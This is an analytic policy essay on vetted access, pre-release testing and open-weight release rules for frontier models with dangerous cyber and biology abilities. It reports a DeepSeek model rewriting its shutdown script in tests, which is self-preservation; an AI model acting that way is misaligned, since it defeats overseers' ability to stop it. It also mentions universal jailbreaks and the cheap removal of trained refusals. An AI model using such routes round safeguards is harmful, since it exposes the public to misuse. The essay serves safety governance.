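OpenAI started with a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme began in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April OpenAI added a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests, so that defenders could, for example, take malware apart to see how it works. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity initiative, and has tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI limits the programme to authorised defensive work.

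OpenAI said it preferred to verify many defenders and give them access in proportion to the risk, a different approach from the one behind Glasswing's first list. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reported in May. It still kept its most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under tighter control.

Vetting also did not remove every restriction. OpenAI trained the later GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse particularly risky requests, and SiliconANGLE reports that customers cannot use it to find weak points in production systems, the live systems that organisations depend on. OpenAI therefore relied less than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview on choosing the right customers, although its restriction could also hinder legitimate testing.

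### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic brought the two approaches closer together on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, as do the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers went to the older Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

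In practice, this is close to Kembery and Reed's matrix. A hospital's security team and a gene-therapy laboratory can each use the dangerous ability it needs without getting the other's. The public also loses less than it would if Anthropic withheld the whole model, since more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in early use never fell back to Opus 4.8. But the classifiers blocked a lot of harmless science, because Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

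The arrangement depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them can use something close to Mythos 5. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic's timing also shows why Kembery and Reed wanted commitments in advance. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it lacked the safeguards needed for a general release of this kind of model, and that as far as it knew, every other developer did too. A week later, it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. It may well have finished them during that week, but it had never published a standard for them to meet, so outsiders could not check its judgment. The US government forced both models off the market for part of that summer.

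In August, Anthropic began offering another kind of access, in which customers get the results of the model's work but cannot instruct it directly. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk because the customer cannot ask for an exploit instead. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar move that month, expanding a programme that builds OpenAI's models into other companies' security products.

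### How vetting works

Anthropic replaced its invitation list in October with a scheme that organisations can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
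| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic first checks identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those seeking Red Team Access must also provide evidence of it. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent report or client reference. For the top tier, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. The US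 government helps review these applications.

The programme also has rules to prevent unauthorised use of approved accounts. Organisations in the upper tiers must attest that they run background checks, use phishing-resistant logins, and control the devices their staff use. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

The data-retention rule for Fable and Mythos models applies here too, and people review some of the requests that Anthropic's software flags. But organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for their internal security work. The exemption protects sensitive information, such as unpatched flaws in a bank's systems, but makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate if one of those accounts is misused. Anthropic plans to let some customers store the data on cloud systems they control.

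Finally, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. These rules come much closer to a responsible access policy than the first Glasswing list did, because applicants can read what each tier requires. But they give Anthropic wide freedom to revoke access, and they include no condition for when the public would get the same abilities.

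### Access lists can leak

Members of a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. Bloomberg reported that the group used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

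Supporters of vetted access can reply that a leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights, because Anthropic could close the account. This is a reasonable point, but a host can only cut off intruders it has noticed, and monitoring designed to spot hacking might well miss intruders who use the model for ordinary tasks. Stricter checks on partners would not have prevented this leak either, because it came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

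### Smaller defenders and other countries wait

Most of the organisations with the fewest security staff were not on the first list. Power, water and healthcare providers joined in larger numbers only in June, and independent researchers could first apply for Mythos models in October, six months after the launch partners. Public bodies also waited, and Tech Brew (2026) contrasted the forum members' access with a report that the US government's own cybersecurity agency lacked the model in April. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got it in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

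The usual reply is that small organisations benefit without using the model. A hospital that runs Windows and Firefox is safer once Microsoft and Mozilla fix flaws in them and the hospital installs the patches. Until it installs them, the patches may help attackers by revealing where the flaws were. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Organisations that are slow to update could therefore face more danger for a while as the large partners fix their products, especially once attackers have similar models.

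Money and indirect access can shorten the wait. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* that OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources. These efforts should help defenders who lack money more than those whose country is the obstacle. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. That is a sensible precaution against hostile governments, but a hospital cannot change its country's laws and may need protection just as much as a hospital elsewhere.

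### Companies draw up the lists

Early access gave large companies commercial advantages as well as safer software. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could start learning to use Mythos Preview before smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most capable models without releasing them to the public.

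There is still a good case for starting with these companies, because their software runs on a very large share of the world's computers and they have staff who can check and repair thousands of flaws. Giving the first 50 places to small firms by lottery would be fairer to competitors but would probably protect fewer people. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to choose, though Anthropic published that estimate for the organisations it added in June, not for its launch partners.

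The conflict of interest remains even if every choice on the list is defensible, because the same company sells the model, selects the customers and judges their conduct. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like it. For now, an applicant rejected from the Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic.

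## The case for a binding outside check before release

Vetted access and frontier safety frameworks both leave the final judgement to the company that sells the model. At Amazon, for example, the team that runs the tests reports a worrying result to a group that includes the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model. Senior leadership then makes the "go/no-go" decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 10% on having people whose job is to challenge management on such decisions.

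Some people, including the head of one leading developer, want outsiders to make the final, legally binding decision on whether a model is released. Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest company has a strong incentive to read them generously when it has a launch date and a rival close behind. OpenAI may have been right to judge its own safeguards good enough to release GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

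### Amodei's proposals

In 2025 Anthropic asked Congress only for transparency rules, which would require developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He had held back earlier because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too soon might have forced companies into useless work, a problem Anthropic had seen with its own policy. Amodei thinks a rigid list of requirements could easily put 95% of the effort into items that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks were now definite enough for binding rules.

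Amodei models his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). He wants a qualified outsider to test every model above a threshold of training compute in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. It could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

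The detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's latest risk report. As one option for enforcement, an agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards on. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

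An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft that hasn't been certified. Under Anthropic's plan, however, a developer could launch a model, publish its test results the same day and face sanctions later. This might be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but not for open weights. Anthropic presents these powers as a range of options and suggests governments might begin with a lighter version.

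Amodei was firmer about timing in a July post about open-weight models on Anthropic's website. He wrote that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted tests, rather than assumptions, to settle whether open models carry extra risk. This reverses the presumption that many supporters of open weights favour. But he didn't say in the post what result would count as a pass.

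### A regulator's decision at the point of release

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stricter design, which it calls "release gate regulation". The developer would notify the government before a large training run and might have to present a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training. The regulator would then decide whether to authorise release. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

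This changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. For Heron, the imaginary model that is dangerous only without its filters, Belfield's regulator could authorise the filtered service but not the publication of the weights. If the testers could not agree on how well the filters worked, the service would have to wait too, whereas under Anthropic's options it could open while they still disagreed.

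Mandatory testing cannot stop a dangerous release unless someone has the power to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block the release. The plan also sets a deadline, after which the developer may release the model even if CAISI has not finished. The deadline protects companies from the real danger of a slow regulator, but it also means that models would be released untested if CAISI were understaffed.

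### What the law requires

The table covers three state laws, China's draft export controls, and the main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it demands | Can a test result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure | No |
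| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Disclosure and a yearly audit | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Disclosure, audits and assessment by a licensed verifier | Yes, but only through an emergency order |
| China's draft export controls | Proposed in October 2026 | Permission to export certain technologies | Apparently not; the controls list technologies, not test scores |

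California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

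None of these laws lets an official stop a release because of a test result. A bad result has legal consequences mainly when the developer has promised to act on it. If Heron's developer had written in its framework that it would withhold such a model and then released it, California could fine the company. If the framework contained no such promise, the company would only have to disclose what it had done. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The EU comes closer because its AI Office can demand corrective steps, but providers there don't need permission to release a model either. The US government did force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, not a law about testing.

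China's draft export rules do require permission, though for a different purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A new open-weight release that involved a listed technology would therefore seem to need a simplified licence. The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, but AsiaOne does not mention a dangerous-capability test as a condition for a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's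 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers above a certain size would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. Such a verifier could tell Heron's developer that its limit was too lax, whereas an ordinary auditor could only tell it whether it had kept to that limit.

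Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves the technical standards to these verifiers instead of fixing them in law. This deals with Amodei's worry about rigid lists. But verifiers would have to apply a very broad standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Many people would find that 1% chance intolerable.

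The bill is stricter about competitors' models. It excludes risk from information that people could already get elsewhere, but only if they could get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's open-weight model already provides the same information.

Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a release. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the government must justify it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Anyone who breaks an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if they do so wilfully.

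The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read broadly, this would let the Secretary block the release of Heron's weights before anyone had planned to misuse them. But the bill does not ensure that anyone could use this power in time to stop a dangerous open-weight release. Developers would not have to submit a model and wait for an answer, and could publish their test results on the day of release. A verifier with continuous access might warn of a danger sooner, but the bill does not require a verdict on each model before launch.

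The original text would also have prevented states from filling this gap, because it barred them from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. The June discussion draft limited its ban on state rules to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill set no end date. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that outline, a state could require approval before release.

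*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first, but Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already urged lawmakers to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

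### Would large companies capture the process?

Approval takes lawyers, testers and time, which a company with billions in revenue can spare more easily than its smaller competitors can. A leading developer asking for the rules also looks suspicious, and in July Amodei had to deny that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives critics further reason for concern, because it found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did had become law.

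Size thresholds are a good answer to the worry about small companies, because no ordinary start-up comes near those in the FRONTIER Act. A developer would need a licensed verifier only if, over three years, it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Even the lighter duty to publish a framework would start only at $1 billion of spending.

But the thresholds leave other models unchecked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. A small company could build a biology model like this without reaching any of the bill's thresholds. Anthropic concedes in its plan that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, yet the bill lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

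A developer could also gain undue influence over its verifiers. If companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the most lenient ones will get the most work. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, paid from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act would let officials revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved proved to be poorly protected. But the Act would still let developers choose their verifiers, and it would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

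The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right for now, if the government hires enough testers. Government testing would also give officials more opportunity to favour or punish particular companies. Anthropic's plan includes two possible protections against this. The agency could act only on violations listed in the law, not on its own view of the risk, and it might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty.

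### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. If a model's weights count as speech, a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing them might violate the First Amendment.

Mark and Scher think courts probably would not protect weights as speech. They rely on *Bernstein*, a case from the 1990s in which a researcher challenged a licensing rule for encryption software. By their account, the courts protected the program's source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but not its object code, the version that only a machine reads. Weights look more like object code, since nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. Courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers write and debate them.

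Opponents can reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so that function can't be neatly separated from expression. Mark and Scher accept that text people write with a model is probably protected speech. They still expect an approval rule to survive, because courts treat a licensing procedure with proper safeguards more leniently than an outright ban on publishing. To defend a ban, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

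This forecast is reasonable, but the law is not settled. *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and both authors work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, warned in March that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" could invite a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders may be easier to defend than a general licence, because they are temporary and the government must give its reasons. But the bill would stop courts from reviewing a provisional order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

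Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of major economic and political importance, so a president could not safely require a check before release by executive order. Agencies are also slow. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire one. The earliest assessments might come about 18 months after the bill became law. By then, developers would probably have released several new generations of models.

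### Foreign open-weight models

An American regulator could block the release of Heron's weights but could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equivalent model. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer broadly enough that it might nominally cover a foreign company offering its model to Americans. But a fine would have little effect on a company with no American business, and people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

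Amodei acknowledged in July that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. This is plausible, but he doesn't explain how either country would check the other's tests.

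To bring other countries in, Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, to certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips, so a government that wanted them would have to regulate its own developers, including those that publish weights. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made huge quantities of chips less important.

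The scheme also requires chip-exporting countries to withhold chips that their companies want to sell. By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for the open-weight developer Alibaba. Lau and colleagues report that none of these had shipped by then, that Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, and that Congress is considering stricter controls. But the approvals did not depend on how Alibaba tests its models, so the United States was giving up bargaining power without asking for safety rules in return.

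China could require tests without a treaty by making them a condition of its proposed export licences. Its promise of easier terms for open-source exports suggests it does not plan to. Until it does, an American pre-release check would cover most of the leading closed models but not the open-weight ones that follow them a few months later.

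## Testing a model whose weights will be public

A government that required a check before release would need a different test for open-weight models, because a model can behave quite differently once it runs outside its developer's servers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Concordia AI to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and that Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A regulator who tested only the hosted service would have seen the lower figure, but people who download the weights get the model without those guardrails.

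### What a test of the hosted service misses

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its filters and monitoring don't cover the copies people download. For Heron, only the uplift measured without filters, 20 points, would apply to the downloaded model.

Trained refusals do remain in the published weights, but people can cheaply remove them. Closed models have this weakness too. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service. That developer could at least detect the attempt and cut off the customer.

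After a developer tests and releases a model, other people retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to tools so that it can act by itself. They upload the results, and others alter those in turn. Toh and Jain point out that the developer's test covered none of these altered copies, and that no mechanism exists for testing them before people use them.

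*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and that standard tests often fail to detect the damage. A clinic that trained an open model on its own letters could make it less safe without knowing.

A developer can test whether its safeguards survive deliberate retraining, which Toh and Jain consider the test that matters for any open-weight release. Alternatively, it can assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model is without them. The second approach, which OpenAI took in 2025, is more cautious because safeguards that withstand current attacks may fail against later ones.

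### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and four colleagues at the company, describes the tests they ran before the release. To simulate a skilled attacker with plenty of money, they trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and let the biology version search the web.

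OpenAI then compared the specially trained versions of gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. They did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that even an attacker's version would stay below High. OpenAI also compared them with open-weight models from other developers. On most of the biology tests, those models, as released, came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models but would not advance it substantially, and this helped it decide to publish.

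The second comparison put gpt-oss at a disadvantage because it compared the most dangerous retrained version of OpenAI's model with ordinary versions of its rivals, which an attacker could also have retrained. If gpt-oss barely stood out even then, its release probably did little to help anyone who already had the others.

The first comparison is less reassuring. Zhang notes that on a test of practical biology know-how, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When several models score almost as well as the experts, a small gap between two of them is weak evidence of which is more dangerous. The timing of the comparison also mattered. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology and protected with filters and monitoring. A model as capable as GPT-5 would have failed the test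 that gpt-oss passed, and OpenAI could not have built those protections into downloadable weights.

The result also depends on the attacker OpenAI assumed. Zhang argues that testers should describe the attacker first, and lists six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. For open weights, time probably deserves more attention than it gets. OpenAI's researchers had the techniques of summer 2025, but an attacker who downloaded gpt-oss that summer can try again in 2028 with newer techniques and help from newer models.

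Even so, this approach is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate. It measures what a capable attacker could get from the model, and it specifies both the threshold and the alternatives already available. Other developers could copy it, although a small company may lack the staff and computing power.

### Few developers test this way

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, argues that most existing evaluation methods assume a closed model and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four approaches meant to fit those risks, then reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

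Chinese developers publish especially few safety test results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only 3.6% of the models, about 31, came with published safety test results. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but a hospital or rival developer can't use unpublished results to learn what a model can do.

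Outsiders can test open models after release because anyone can download them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was close behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, which makes the comparison of its hacking ability with GLM-5.2's less certain.

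Refusals hinder the many people who might misuse a model but lack the skill to remove them, though they would not stop a skilled attacker. An unskilled person at least has to find out how to get round a refusal or look for a copy that someone else has altered. GLM-5.2 lacks these refusals, so that person can ask it directly. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, though it was more careful with its staged release of GLM-5.3.

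SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks defenders gain more, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. He seems right about hospitals, at least in the short term. Closed models also have serious weaknesses, though their developers can at least repair them. The Next Web reports that Far.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

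Some companies now sell or give away replacements for the guardrails that aren't released with a model's weights. Mistral, for instance, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A bank that runs an open model for its customers could use it to block harmful requests. This protects the bank's service from misuse, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who would run a private copy of the model without the classifier.

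### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Since people can train away refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous things. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology from a training set and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. These models knew much less about the removed subjects than models trained on the full set, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

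The gap also lasted when the filtered models were further trained on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. This is good evidence that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. An attacker would have to find the material, prepare it and pay for much more training.

There are two reasons for caution. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so an attacker with good documents or a search tool could fill some of the gaps. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer some of the missing information from the ordinary biology in its training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model still scored close to the best models on the know-how test.

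Filtering works less well for hacking. Knowledge of how to produce a particular pathogen is in a fairly small number of specialised documents, and a model can be an excellent programmer or tutor without it. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary software work. Someone who repairs a memory error has to understand how it arises and what it allows, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking through this shared knowledge, without special training. A developer could remove every tutorial on writing exploits from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, unless it also removed so much programming material that nobody would want the model.

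The Actualno article reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. This may well stop casual misuse. But if a model keeps the underlying coding skill, further training might restore much of what its developer removed. Evaluators therefore need to test the model after trying to restore those abilities. A good safety score for the model as released would show very little.

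### DeepSeek's December 2026 policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which includes rules specifically for publishing weights. The company reaffirmed that it will keep publishing open weights, but its most capable models will have to meet extra conditions.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are almost the same as the four risks on the EU Code's fixed list, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. 程 writes that in each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

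The answer to the last question depends on how people will get the model, so DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloads separately. Approval for the service does not carry over to the weights. Every model DeepSeek wants to publish must also be tested in all four areas without the service's guardrails, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Evaluations of what a model tends to do are harder to use when anyone can download its weights. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. A model's inclinations matter for accidents, because most users will run it more or less unchanged, but they are weak evidence about misuse, because an attacker can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

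#### Three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with other developers' strongest open-weight model and with their leading models that people can use only through a controlled service, and puts it in a tier. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area rather than using an overall ranking. A "red line" is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

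| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red line |

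For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate, and 程 lists it among the company's measures. DeepSeek also relies on licences and terms of use that cover the harms in its policy, but these are unlikely to deter an attacker. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

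If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

An ethics committee oversees all this. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two deputies, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. The company will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

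#### Wren, Finch and Kestrel

Suppose DeepSeek has trained three models and tested each for dangerous capability on a scale from 0 to 100. The models and scores are imaginary.

| Model | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Closed frontier | 70 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 64 |
| Wren | 45 | 55 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
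| Finch | 58 | 55 | 38 | 27 | 44.5 |
| Kestrel | 40 | 76 | 30 | 20 | 41.5 |

Wren is below the strongest open-weight model in every area, so it is L1 in all of them. DeepSeek can publish Wren's weights once the model passes the usual assessment.

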